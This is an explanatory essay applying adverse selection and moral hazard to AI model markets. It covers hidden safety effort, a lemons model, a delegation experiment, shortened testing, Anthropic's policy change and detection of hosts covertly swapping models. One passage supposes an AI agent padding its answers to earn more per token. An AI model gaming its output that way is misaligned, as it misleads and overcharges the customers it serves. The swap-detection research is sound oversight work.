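# Adverse selection and moral hazard in markets for AI model safety

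## What buyers of an AI model cannot see

Companies buy access to AI models much as they buy other software. They pay a subscription or a fee per request, send questions and documents over the internet, and get answers back. They cannot tell from the answers how the model will behave in situations that have not come up yet, or how much work its maker put into keeping it safe.

Economists have studied trades in which one side knows more than the other for over fifty years, usually using the examples of used cars, insurance policies and employees. They distinguish two ways such trades go wrong. In adverse selection, sellers know the quality of what they sell but buyers do not, and the resulting terms of sale drive out or discourage the better sellers. In moral hazard, a party takes too little care because others bear the losses from an accident and cannot see how much care it took.

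### The parties and the product

The developer trains the model, and the host runs it on servers and sells access to it. Often one company does both, but some developers publish their model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), so anyone with enough hardware can be a host. The customer pays to use the model. A third party is anyone outside the deal whom the model may harm, such as a patient whose hospital bought a diagnostic assistant. Regulators set rules for the rest.

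Insurers take on part of the possible losses in return for a premium. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), an insurer may inspect its clients and insist on precautions, much as a regulator would, but the cover it sells gives them less reason to be careful. Trout works for a company that insures AI.

The expert survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses a similar list of actors, taken from American and Australian government standards. The list includes "deployers", organisations that build AI systems into their own work or into products for others. A deployer that buys a model and resells it inside an accounting package knows less about the model than the seller does, but more than its own customers do.

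Product law treats safety as a property of the thing sold. Under the European Union's new product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. The directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

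Buyers of an AI model cannot see how likely it is to do serious damage when they use it. The damage may come from malfunction, as when a model gets a drug dose wrong, or from poor alignment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Customers who suffer the damage may not much care which of the two caused it.

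The developer knows much about this disposition that the customer does not. Bengio and colleagues give as examples the training data, the safety problems found during development and the results of internal tests. Companies keep much of this private, sometimes for legitimate reasons such as security or trade secrets. Outsiders can hardly check it by building a copy, since a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that developers cannot always predict how a new model will behave, so even the developer may not know what the customer most wants to know.

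### Type, effort and chance

Here, a model's hidden type is its disposition to behave well or badly, which is fixed at the time of sale and which the customer cannot see. Hidden effort is the costly safety work that the developer or host does where the customer cannot observe it, including filtering the training data, testing, extra training against bad behaviour, and monitoring the model once it is in use.

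Hidden types and hidden effort do not always cause market failure. Hidden types lead to adverse selection only if the terms on offer push the better types out of the market, and hidden effort leads to moral hazard only if someone does too little as a result. A developer that bore all the losses from its model would have reason to do the safety work even if no one could observe it.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality, gives an example of a hidden type. In its simulated market, some low-quality systems have the same measured accuracy as high-quality ones, so a buyer cannot tell them apart by comparing accuracy scores. They differ in the quality of their data, and therefore in how well they handle new cases.

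One form of hidden effort is a host's choice of which model to run. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) points out that a host can quietly send requests to a cheaper model than the one the customer wants. In the paper's benchmark data, two older Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeed on 61% and 50% of tasks respectively, and Opus costs about 3.4 times as much to run. A host that replaced Opus with Sonnet would save about 70% of its running cost, and the customer would see about eleven more failures per hundred tasks. Since Opus already fails on 39 tasks in a hundred, no single failure would reveal the swap. This example concerns general quality, and serious safety failures are much rarer than failed tasks, so customers have even less evidence for judging safety.

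The economist Kenneth Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, called moral hazard "hidden action" and adverse selection "hidden information", arguing that the older terms came from insurance and "are really applicable only to special cases". The term "moral hazard" comes from fire insurance, which makes owners less cautious. Adverse selection occurs in life insurance when the same premium for everyone most attracts people who know they are likely to die young. In both cases the buyer knows more than the seller. With AI models the seller knows more, and Arrow's names apply whichever side has the information.

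Hidden effort is a hidden action, and a hidden type is one kind of hidden information. Arrow's category of hidden information also includes anything else that one side has observed and the other has not. For example, a customer may see a host switch off a feature without knowing whether the host's incident reports justified it.

The pieces fit into one line:

x = f(θ, e, ε)

Here x is what the customer experiences over the year, θ (theta) is the model's type, e is effort and ε (epsilon) is chance, meaning everything nobody controls, such as which requests arrive. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) uses nearly the same formula for the value of a job, which rises with the worker's type and costly action and has a random part. The client observes neither type nor action, so the payment can depend only on the result.

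Adverse selection is the problem of not seeing θ, and moral hazard is the problem of not seeing e. Buyers can't work out either one from the outcome, because the outcome also depends on chance, ε. Arrow points out that if the action alone determined the outcome, the other side could infer the action from it. With chance included, a customer who has had a bad year has one equation with three unknowns, θ, e and ε.

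### Before or after the contract

The usual way to tell adverse selection from moral hazard is by timing. In *The Theory of Contracts*, Hart and Holmstrom (1986) classify a case as adverse selection if one side has private information before the contract, and as moral hazard if the two sides start out equally informed. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Moral Hazard*, gives the example of an employer and a worker. The problem is moral hazard if the employer knows the worker's ability but cannot see his effort, and adverse selection if only the worker knows his ability from the start. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, between information about type before an interaction and action during it.

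Economists have never fully agreed on these terms. Arrow used "hidden information" as another name for adverse selection, but Hart and Holmstrom used it for a type of moral hazard in which one side learns something after signing the contract. Rasmusen uses five categories and concedes that they "are not uniformly recognized".

AI models raise a more serious difficulty for the timing test, which is that much of the safety work comes before the first customer signs anything. Suppose that a developer skips three months of testing in the spring and starts selling in the autumn. The timing test files the autumn sale under adverse selection, because by then the developer knows what it skipped. But skipping the tests was a choice, and the developer made it with an eye to what the autumn's customers would be able to see and would pay for. Safety work done before the sale is still effort. Writing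 e₀ for effort before the sale and e₁ for effort after it, the formula becomes

x = f(θ(e₀), e₁, ε)

so that early effort reaches the customer by way of the model's type (with some luck in the training, too). Zhang and colleagues build in a similar link, in which what a worker does today helps to determine its type tomorrow.

A more useful test is whether different terms of sale would have changed what the buyer cannot see. If customers who could check the model's safety, or who paid by results, would have received a safer model, the problem is one of effort, regardless of when the work was done. If the model would have been just as flawed anyway, the problem is one of type. The answer can depend on who is asking. For a customer who signs after safety tests were skipped, the model's safety can no longer be changed by the terms of the sale, but a regulator concerned with the next five years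 of models can treat skipping tests as a decision that better incentives might change.

Third parties have no contract with the seller, so the distinction between problems that arise before a contract and those that arise after it does not apply to them. In Arrow's account of accidents, a driver who causes a collision is the party with the hidden action, and the person hit can observe the damage but not the driver's care. The same description fits someone harmed by an AI model, but that person never agreed a price and so has no means of rewarding care. Bengio and colleagues observe that many potential harms from AI fall on outsiders, which leaves companies with too little reason to spend money on preventing them. Better information alone would not fix this, because a bystander who knew everything about a model would still have no payment to withhold.

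### The company or the AI agent

Some authors treat the AI system itself as the better-informed party. Zhang and colleagues imagine labour markets in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire themselves out. Each agent has a type and picks a level of effort, which means computing power and other costs. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, simulated a market of this kind, where language models bid for jobs or spend the time training instead. No participant observes the agents' skills directly, and the platform awards jobs on price and public reputation. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* also treats the AI agents as the party that may slack. Economic jargon encourages the confusion, since it calls the better-informed party "the agent" whether or not that party is an AI.

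These are reasonable ways to study delegation to software, but a customer contracts with a company. The developer or host collects the fee, pays any damages and decides how much to spend on safety. For the customer, that company is therefore the informed party, and the model's disposition is a characteristic of the product.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of the difference. An AI agent whose owner charges by the token (a fragment of text) has an incentive to write needlessly long answers. They suggest that this might come from faults in the agent's training, or from training it to maximise its company's profit. If the training was faulty, the customer has bought a model of a bad type, possibly from a company that does not know about the fault. The customer faces hidden action if the company chose to train the agent for profit.

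### A running example

In this invented example, amounts are in millions of dollars a year. A model that never failed would be worth 100 to a customer. A serious failure costs the customer 200 and happens at most once a year. A flawed model has a 10% chance of a serious failure each year and costs 78 to supply. A sound model has a 2% chance and costs 88, because the developer spends an extra 10 on safety work. For simplicity, the developer also hosts the model, the customer counts a 10% chance of losing 200 as a loss of 20, and failures do not harm third parties.

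| | Flawed model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| Value before failures | 100 | 100 |
| Yearly chance of serious failure | 10% | 2% |
| Expected loss from failure | 20 | 4 |
| Worth to the customer | 80 | 96 |
| Cost of supply | 78 | 88 |
| Gain to share between the two sides | 2 | 8 |

The safety work saves the customer 16 and costs 10, so it is worth doing. If customers could recognise a sound model, any price between 88 and 96 would leave both sides better off. For a flawed model the range is only 78 to 80.

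But customers cannot tell a sound model from a flawed one. A developer that charges the sound model's price for a flawed one keeps the extra 10. The customer is 16 worse off on average but will usually not find out, because a flawed model gets through the year without a serious failure nine times in ten. A customer who started with even odds that the model was sound would put the chance at 98/(98 + 90), or about 52%, after one failure-free year. After a failure, the chance would drop to 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%, which is reason to suspect the model is flawed but far from proof.

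The same figures fit either problem. The problem is hidden type if some developers have sound models and others have flawed ones, each knows which it has, and none can change that by the time of sale. This is the setting of the economist George Akerlof's argument that owners of good used cars may withdraw them when buyers will pay only for average quality. The problem is hidden effort if every developer could supply either model and decides each year whether to spend the 10.

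Customers need to know whether they face hidden type or hidden effort because the standard remedies differ. For hidden type, economists recommend signals, certificates and menus of contracts. For hidden effort, they recommend monitoring and payment by results. Warranties, liability and insurance act on both. A customer who chooses a remedy for the wrong problem can spend a lot of money without reducing the risk. Suppose the problem is hidden type, and the customer pays an inspector to monitor the host every day after the sale. The inspector may truthfully report that the host serves exactly the model it advertised and does all the maintenance it promised. If that model is flawed, the customer still faces an expected loss of 20 instead of 4, and also has to pay the inspector. Or suppose the problem is hidden effort, which the developer has to renew every year. Even if a certificate issued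 at launch is accurate, the developer can stop the safety work the next morning and save the 10 it would have cost.

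## Hidden model type: does the market for lemons describe AI models?

### Akerlof's used cars

The standard account of adverse selection is Akerlof's (1970) article about used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. In its example, people buy new cars without knowing whether they are getting a good one or a "lemon", American slang for a car that keeps breaking down. After driving the car for a while, the owner has a good idea which it is, but a second-hand buyer can't tell, so good and bad used cars sell at the same price. The owner of a good car can't get what it is worth and tends to keep it, while owners of lemons are glad to sell. Buyers know this and expect a lemon, which holds the price down.

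Akerlof compares this to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, but notes that the comparison is imperfect. The buyer and seller can presumably both tell good coins from bad ones, but only the seller can tell a good car from a lemon.

If there are many grades of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, the quality x of used cars ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car should be sold. But at a price of p, owners only offer cars worth p or less to them. The average quality of those cars is p/2, so they are worth 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p to buyers, which is less than the price. At a price of 1, the worse half of the cars come up for sale, and buyers value them at 0.75 on average. If the price drops to 0.75, owners withdraw the best of those cars, and the process repeats until the price reaches zero. This happens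 only because owners know more than buyers about each car. If they didn't, both sides would go by the average quality and trade would continue.

Most later explanations use only two qualities. *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' explanation of the work for which Akerlof shared that year's Nobel prize in economics, states that sellers of good items leave the market if a good item is worth more to them than an average item is worth to buyers. If lemons are rare enough, both kinds sell. In an example from Autor's MIT lecture notes, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (2004), good used cars are worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to their owners, and lemons are worth $1,000 to buyers. The good cars leave the market once lemons make up more than 40% of the total.

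### Sound and flawed models at one price

The hidden-type version of the running example works the same way. Suppose that a share q of the models on offer is sound. Customers know q but can't tell the models apart, so the most they will pay is

96q + 80(1 − q) = 80 + 16q

A sound model costs 88 to supply, so its developer covers the cost only if q is at least one half.

At q = 0.4 the price is 86.4. Developers of sound models would lose 1.6 on every customer, so they withdraw. Customers realise that only flawed models are left, and the price falls to 80. With ten models on offer, four sound and six flawed, trade could have produced a total gain of 4 × 8 + 6 × 2 = 44. Only the 12 from flawed models remains. The developers of flawed models are also worse off, earning 2 per customer instead of 8.4. Akerlof similarly argues that the harm dishonest traders do includes the honest business they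 drive away as well as what they take from the people they cheat.

At q = 0.6 the price is 89.6 and every developer sells. Some customers overpay for a flawed model and others underpay for a sound one, but no gains from trade are lost. However, a sound model earns its developer 1.6 per customer, while a flawed one earns 11.6.

### Which of the premises hold

Akerlof's argument applies to AI models only if they differ in disposition and developers know which type they have while customers can't tell. Both types must also sell at the same price, and developers of sound models must withdraw them from the market when that price is too low.

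Models behave differently from one another in tests, but every customer of a given model gets the same weights, whereas each used car has its own history. This makes a flawed model easier to detect than a flawed car. One customer learns little from a year of use, but a hundred customers who pooled their records for the year would expect about ten serious failures from a flawed model and two from a sound one. If they called a model flawed after six or more failures, they would misjudge about 2% of sound models and 6% of flawed ones, assuming that failures are independent. To do this, they would have to report failures and trace them to the model before the developer replaced it. Bengio and colleagues point out that harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and such harms would not show up in the pooled records.

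Developers probably don't always know their model's type. If they don't, they can't hold back the good models, and the market behaves like Autor's example of new cars, where dealers who don't sort good cars from lemons sell them all at the average price.

Customers know less than developers, but they do have some information about a model's safety. *Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) considers a data scientist who has to pick a model for an organisation and cannot see how the developer trained it or on what data. The data scientist can still look at benchmarks (standard tests) for honesty and other aspects of alignment, read the developer's published description of the model, and try prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Even a weak test can make a large difference. Suppose that 90% of sound models and 40% of flawed ones pass it. If 40% of models are sound, a pass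 raises the chance that a model is sound to 60%, and the price customers will pay to 89.6. The 90% of sound models that pass would then stay on the market.

Developers charge different prices for models of different capability, so the premise of a single price is not literally true. The argument still holds if customers can't infer soundness from the price. In the example, customers could infer from a price of 87 that a model is flawed, because no developer of a sound model could cover its costs at that price. They would learn nothing from a price of 89, since a flawed model can sell at that price too. Models also carry their developers' names. Akerlof lists brand names among the institutions that counteract the lemons problem, because a disappointed customer can buy less from the same company in future.

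### How people choose among unreliable AI systems

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, ran an experiment on the customers' side of the argument. Their 330 participants, recruited through Prolific, each made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a photograph showed skin cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and a correct answer earned 30 coins either way. After each decision, they immediately learned whether the answer was right and then got a new pool of ten systems.

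The pool contained three, six or nine lemons, and nobody told the participants how many. Good systems were right 90% of the time. The paper's payoff calculations use 15% as the lemons' accuracy, although another passage gives 15% as their error rate.

Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the lemons had the same high score as the good systems. With six lemons in the pool, for example, six systems had a high score and four of those were good. Each of these six groups had 50 people. Another 30 people faced nine lemons but saw both the accuracy score and the quality of the training data, which together identified the one good system for certain.

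Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own, which would earn them 16.5 coins per decision. They counted these forgone earnings as a cost of delegating. A good system earns 27 coins on average and a lemon earns 4.5. The table shows the expected gain or loss from delegating one decision. Each cell gives the published prediction first, followed in brackets by the figure calculated from the accuracies and payments just described. The two figures differ in several cells but always have the same sign.

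| What participants saw | 3 lemons in 10 | 6 lemons in 10 | 9 lemons in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 4.5 (3.75) | −3 (−3) | −8.25 (−9.75) |
| Accuracy score | 8.79 (7.69) | 3 (3) | −4.875 (−6.375) |
| Accuracy and data quality | not run | not run | 12 (10.5) |

Someone of average ability who wanted to earn the most would therefore always delegate if the pool had three lemons. With six lemons, they would delegate only if they could see accuracy scores, and with nine, only if they could see everything.

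The participants did not come close to this. In the names-only and accuracy-score groups combined, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three lemons, 48% with six and 33% with nine. Seeing accuracy scores did not significantly change how often they delegated. They overestimated how common lemons were when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and their estimates hardly improved with experience.

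The scores helped participants choose better systems. Over ten decisions, participants who saw scores earned 36 more coins than the names-only group when there were three lemons and 24 more when there were six, or roughly one extra correct answer. With nine lemons, the difference was only 8 coins and could have been due to chance.

People with full information earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw only names. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, though they could always pick a system that was right nine times in ten. Delegating so little cost them 147 coins on average over the whole experiment, nearly a fifth of what they could expect to earn by delegating every decision. Erlei and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted the AI.

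These mistakes would matter in a market where prices can move. Suppose 60% of models are sound but customers believe only 40% are. Customers will pay 86.4, and sellers of sound models will leave a market in which they could have covered their costs. The opposite mistake keeps sound models on sale, but customers overpay. Erlei and colleagues could not observe either effect, because they fixed the price of delegating and had no sellers who could enter, leave or change what they offered. They also defined quality as accuracy and good training data, and did not measure alignment. If their lemons were wrong 85% of the time, they were also much easier to detect than the flawed model in the running example.

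### Would sound models leave the market?

Akerlof's owners keep their good cars because they can go on driving them. Production costs can have the same effect. *Persuasion in Lemons Markets* (Di Giovan Paolo and Higueras, 2025) assumes that better products cost more to produce, so their sellers need a higher price. In either case, the seller of a good product must give up something that they could keep by not selling.

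A developer gives up much less by selling than a car owner does, because it can sell access to a model and still use the model, as long as it has enough computing power for both. So if sound models leave the market, the reason is probably the cost of supplying them, which depends on when the developer pays for safety.

Suppose first that the whole extra 10 goes on training data and tests before the model is launched (the 10 is one year's share of that spending). After that, a sound model costs 78 a year to run, the same as a flawed one. At a price of 86.4, the developer takes in 8.4 more than its running costs. That is less than the 10 it needs to recover its safety spending, but it would recover nothing if it withdrew the model. Even at a price of 80, it does better by selling. So the sound model stays on the market however few other sound models there are.

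The damage occurs when a developer builds its next model. The developer knows that customers will pay the same whether or not it does the safety work, so it can save 10 by skipping that work. If every developer does this, all the new models will be flawed and the price will be 80. The result looks like Akerlof's, with only flawed models on sale at a low price, but the cause is hidden effort. Sound models are missing because nobody built them, not because sellers withdrew them, and developers would have built them if customers had been able to check.

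Akerlof makes a version of this argument on the first page of his article, where he notes that when buyers judge products by an average, most of the return to good quality goes to the sellers as a group. In a market of ten models, a developer that makes its model sound raises q by 0.1 and the price by 1.6. All ten developers get the higher price. If each serves one customer, the group gains 16, but the developer that improved its model gets only 1.6 of that and pays 10.

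Developers may also spend too little on safety when nothing is hidden from customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that pays for safety training up front and then bargains over fees with the businesses that will use its model. The cost of running the model does not depend on how safe it is, and the businesses know how much the provider has spent. The provider may still underinvest because it receives only part of the benefit. In the running example, suppose the two sides split the gain equally after the developer has spent 10 on safety. A sound model earns the developer half of 96 − 78, or 9, which is less than the 10 it spent. A flawed model earns it half of 80 − 78, or 1, with no safety spending, so the developer would build the flawed one. Tsoy's model covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel company's chatbot giving unqualified legal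 advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

Extra testing can also delay a release, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the developer may then lose market share to less cautious competitors. The developer has already taken any such loss by the time the model goes on sale, so it is a reason to test the next model less, but not to withdraw this one.

If soundness costs something every time a customer uses the model, however, a low price could drive sound models out, as in Akerlof's market, because a developer can avoid those costs by withdrawing the model. A sound model might answer more slowly because it checks its work, or turn down paid requests that a flawed model would accept. The host might also pay people to monitor it.

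But if customers wouldn't notice, the developer may find it easier to switch off the checks or cut monitoring staff than to withdraw the model. It can then keep selling at the same price and pocket the savings, so the problem is again one of hidden effort. Sound models leave the market only if the recurring costs are built into the model, or if the developer would rather stop selling than cut them.

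Let r be the part of the 10 that recurs with use and that the developer cannot or will not cut. Supplying a sound model then costs 78 + r, so it stays on the market as long as

80 + 16q ≥ 78 + r, or q ≥ (r − 2)/16

If all of the 10 recurs, at least half the models must be sound for sound models to stay, as before. If r, the part that recurs, is 6, a quarter is enough, and if r is 2 or less, sound models never leave. At q = 0.4, they leave only if r is more than 8.4. So the lemons model could describe a service whose safety depends mainly on constant checking, but it fits poorly if safety comes mainly from training.

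Some economists have combined adverse selection and moral hazard by letting the seller choose quality in secret before the sale. In Dilme (2019), *Pre-trade private investments*, the seller of a durable good can invest in its quality, and a buyer who has not seen the investment then makes a single offer. The seller invests only some of the time, so the buyer faces a mix of good and bad products. The secrecy leaves the buyer worse off without benefiting the seller. *Endogenous Lemon Markets* adds a similar secret choice to Akerlof's model and finds that it can make the market unravel further. In both models, though, a good item is also worth more to its seller. That assumption fits a machine or a start-up better than an AI model, which the developer can sell and still use.

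### Careful developers and cheaper rivals

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that independent auditors should examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. They write that without some such mechanism, the markets for these systems are "prone to adverse selection", because responsible developers have higher safety costs, while less cautious ones "can make similar claims at lower expense".

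Part of this is Akerlof's argument. If both kinds of developer make the same claims and customers can't check them, sound and flawed models will sell at the same price. But Brundage and colleagues describe a difference in costs, not better models leaving the market. Less cautious developers have lower costs because they choose to do less, so the problem is at least partly one of effort. In the running example, such a developer could have spent the extra 10 but didn't, because customers would not have paid any more for the model.

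Much of the rest of their case for audits is also about effort. They worry that companies press their safety teams to approve models in time for a launch, and expect a developer facing an audit may invest in safeguards earlier. They also warn that if only some companies accept audits, the responsible ones will bear the cost and be at a disadvantage.

Their claim fits adverse selection better if it is about companies instead of models. Suppose that some founders would rather close their company than cut back on testing. At a price of 86.4, they would fall 1.6 short of covering their full costs on each customer. They would keep selling the models they had already trained, but might not be able to raise the money to train another. Similar founders might foresee this and never start a company. Creane and Jeitschko (2009) study this kind of decision in *Endogenous Entry in Markets with Adverse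 Selection*. The market would lose its careful developers over several generations of models, even if no developer withdrew a sound model. This requires carefulness to be a lasting trait of the company. If a change of management or a fall in revenue can end it, carefulness is better treated as effort.

The value of an audit depends on whether developers can choose between building a sound model and a flawed one. Suppose a perfect and free audit covers ten models that would otherwise sell at one price. In the first case, four models are sound and six are flawed, nobody can change type, and all of the safety cost recurs. The audit then brings the four sound models back to the market and raises the total gain from trade from 12 to 44. In the second case, every developer can choose. Without the audit, all ten build flawed models, for a total gain of 20. With it, a sound model can earn its developer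 up to 8 and a flawed one no more than 2, so all ten build sound models and the total gain is 80.

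## Hidden developer effort: safety work that customers cannot observe

Moral hazard arises when developers can choose between building a sound model and a flawed one, and customers can't see which they chose. This assumes that safety work is costly, that customers can't see it, that it makes a good result more likely but not certain, and that someone other than the developer bears at least part of the loss from a failure.

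*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) applies the same premises to a worker and an employer. The worker chooses an amount of effort t at a personal cost C(t). The benefit goes to the employer, who sees only a result that depends partly on chance. The worker may therefore hold back effort, but this problem disappears if any one premise is removed. If effort cost nothing, the worker would have no reason to hold back. An employer who could watch the worker could reward work and punish shirking, as Social Science Space points out in an account of Holmstrom's earlier research. The problem would also disappear if chance played no part in the result, or if the worker bore the whole loss.

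The first three premises fit AI safety work well. The work takes staff, computing power and time, customers see little of it, and even the sound model in the running example fails one year in fifty. The fourth premise holds to varying degrees. In the example, safety work costs 10 and lowers the yearly chance of failure by 8 percentage points, so it pays only if a failure costs the developer more than 125 (8% of 125 is 10). The customer's loss is 200, so a developer that bore half of it, or 100, would still skip the work.

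Losing the customer's business wouldn't be enough to deter the developer either. A sound model earns its developer at most 8 a year, so the customer would have to stay away for nearly sixteen years. But if each failure made the news and drove away sixteen customers for a year, skipping the work would no longer pay. A well-known developer may therefore take more care than its contracts give it reason to, provided customers hear about failures and blame the right company.

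### Safety work at a fixed price

Suppose a customer agrees to a fixed price p for the year, and the developer then decides whether to do the safety work. The developer earns p − 88 if it does the work and p − 78 if it doesn't, so it saves 10 by skipping the work, whatever the price.

| Price | Safety work | Developer's gain | Customer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | done | 8 | 0 |
| 96 | skipped | 18 | −16 |
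| 80 | done | −8 | 16 |
| 80 | skipped | 2 | 0 |

A customer who believes a promise of safety work and pays 96 can expect to lose 16. A customer who expects the developer to skip the work will pay no more than 80, which is what the flawed model is worth, and the developer earns 2 at that price. If the developer could bind itself to do the work, it could charge up to 96 and earn up to 8. Any price between 90 and 96 would leave both sides better off than they are at 80. For example, at 93 the developer would earn 5 and the customer would gain 3.

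Once customers suspect that a developer may cut corners on safety work they cannot observe, the developer is worse off for having that freedom. It would give the freedom up if customers could be sure that it had done so. Contracts and outside auditors can provide that assurance. A statement of good intentions is not enough, because a developer that planned to skip the work would make the same statement.

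### Safety work before release

Before anyone can buy a model, its developer decides how much safety work to do on it and how long the tests may take.

In April 2025, people who had tested OpenAI's models told the Financial Times that the time for testing had shrunk. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, a newer and more capable model. They described the testing as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Fewer days do not prove less effort, since automated tests can get through more in a day, but the people who called the testing less thorough had been involved in it. If they were right, this is a case of hidden effort, because customers learned of the problem only when testers talked to a newspaper.

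Outsiders know even less about how companies run their models internally. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a warning from the research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, that many times "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Customers cannot observe this effort either, but an accident inside the company would mainly hurt the company and third parties, so even a customer who knew the safeguards were missing might see no reason to pay less.

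Customers can see that a safety report is late or missing, but they can't tell from that whether the company skipped the tests or only the paperwork. Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental, in March 2025. It published the model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 that April, saying it was not a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

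Anthropic's best-known change was to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the company announced it itself. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own.

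In the policy document, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons when announcing the change. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for joint action; governments had moved slowly; and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards required at higher levels. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

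Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with a system in which it publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and issues a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it has broken its commitments.

The change is not hidden effort, because customers could read about it the same day and take their business elsewhere. It also does not show that Anthropic now does less safety work. The company says that the old policy pushed it to build better filters against dangerous content, and it has kept those filters. If the risk reports are candid, outsiders may even learn more than before.

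The change matters more because it shows that a developer can revise its promises. In the running example, both sides gain if the developer can bind itself, but a policy it is free to rewrite does not bind it. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, four of them after the February change. The policy also deals with catastrophic risks, and most of the people they would harm are not customers.

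Developers have also held models back. OpenAI dropped a planned model in September 2026 (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*, 2026). On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A developer that cared only about this year's fees would be unlikely to do this, so these companies must expect to bear some of the losses from a failure, or care about safety for other reasons. But everyone can see whether a company has released a model, so holding one back is weak evidence of how much testing the company does in private.

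### Which model the host serves

After the sale, the host decides every day which model to run and how closely to monitor it. Serving a cheaper model than the one advertised is the best-studied way of reducing this effort. In the earlier example of two Anthropic models, the swap cut running costs by about 70%.

A host can also save money by quantising the same model, which means storing its weights with less precision so that it needs less memory and usually runs faster. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) consider this practice in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and note that a host may reroute requests for innocent reasons, such as heavy demand, and that small changes to a model can unintentionally affect its safety.

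Cai and colleagues compare several ways of detecting a model swap from the outside. The simplest use only the model's answers. In earlier research, trained classifiers could tell the text of different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. When Cai and colleagues tried this on four models and their quantised versions, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. Asking the model what it is didn't help much either. It might name its family and developer, but it rarely gave its size or level of precision correctly, and a host can instruct it to claim another identity.

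Benchmarks also failed to distinguish a quantised model from the original. On a broad test of knowledge, one large model scored 78.2% before quantisation and 77.8% after. A dishonest host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model.

A more sophisticated test compares the statistical pattern of many answers from the host with that of answers from a trusted copy of the model. It could detect quantisation in some larger models if the host used the quantised version for every request. But when the host used it for only one request in five, the test flagged the host about as often as it would have flagged an honest one.

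Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each word fragment, though these also varied somewhat with hardware and software. The auditor also needs a copy of the genuine model for comparison, and the host has to release the log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven services they examined, including Anthropic's, released none. The researchers thought the most robust solution was special hardware that certifies which model is running, but hosts have to agree to install it.

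Detection has improved since then. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a method that asks a model for random numbers or strings. Each language model departs from randomness in a distinctive way, so its answers work as a fingerprint. Within one family of models, IRIS scored a substitute as more suspicious than the genuine model in 99% of comparisons. When a host replaced three requests in ten with a different model, IRIS detected it 85% of the time on average, and it wrongly flagged an honest host 1.7% of the time. The 85% and 1.7% figures cover only pairs of models whose fingerprints differed clearly enough.

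Evidence from real markets is more mixed. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite a 2026 study of "shadow" services, which resell access to well-known models. About 45.8% of these services failed a fingerprint check, and one that claimed to offer GPT-5 appeared to be running a small Chinese model, GLM-4-9B. Another study recorded silent downgrades and billing errors. When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare companies that hosted the same model, 14 of 15 pairs gave detectably different outputs. They attribute this to differences in precision and software, so it does not show that the hosts cheated, but customers who buy "the same model" from two hosts often get slightly different products.

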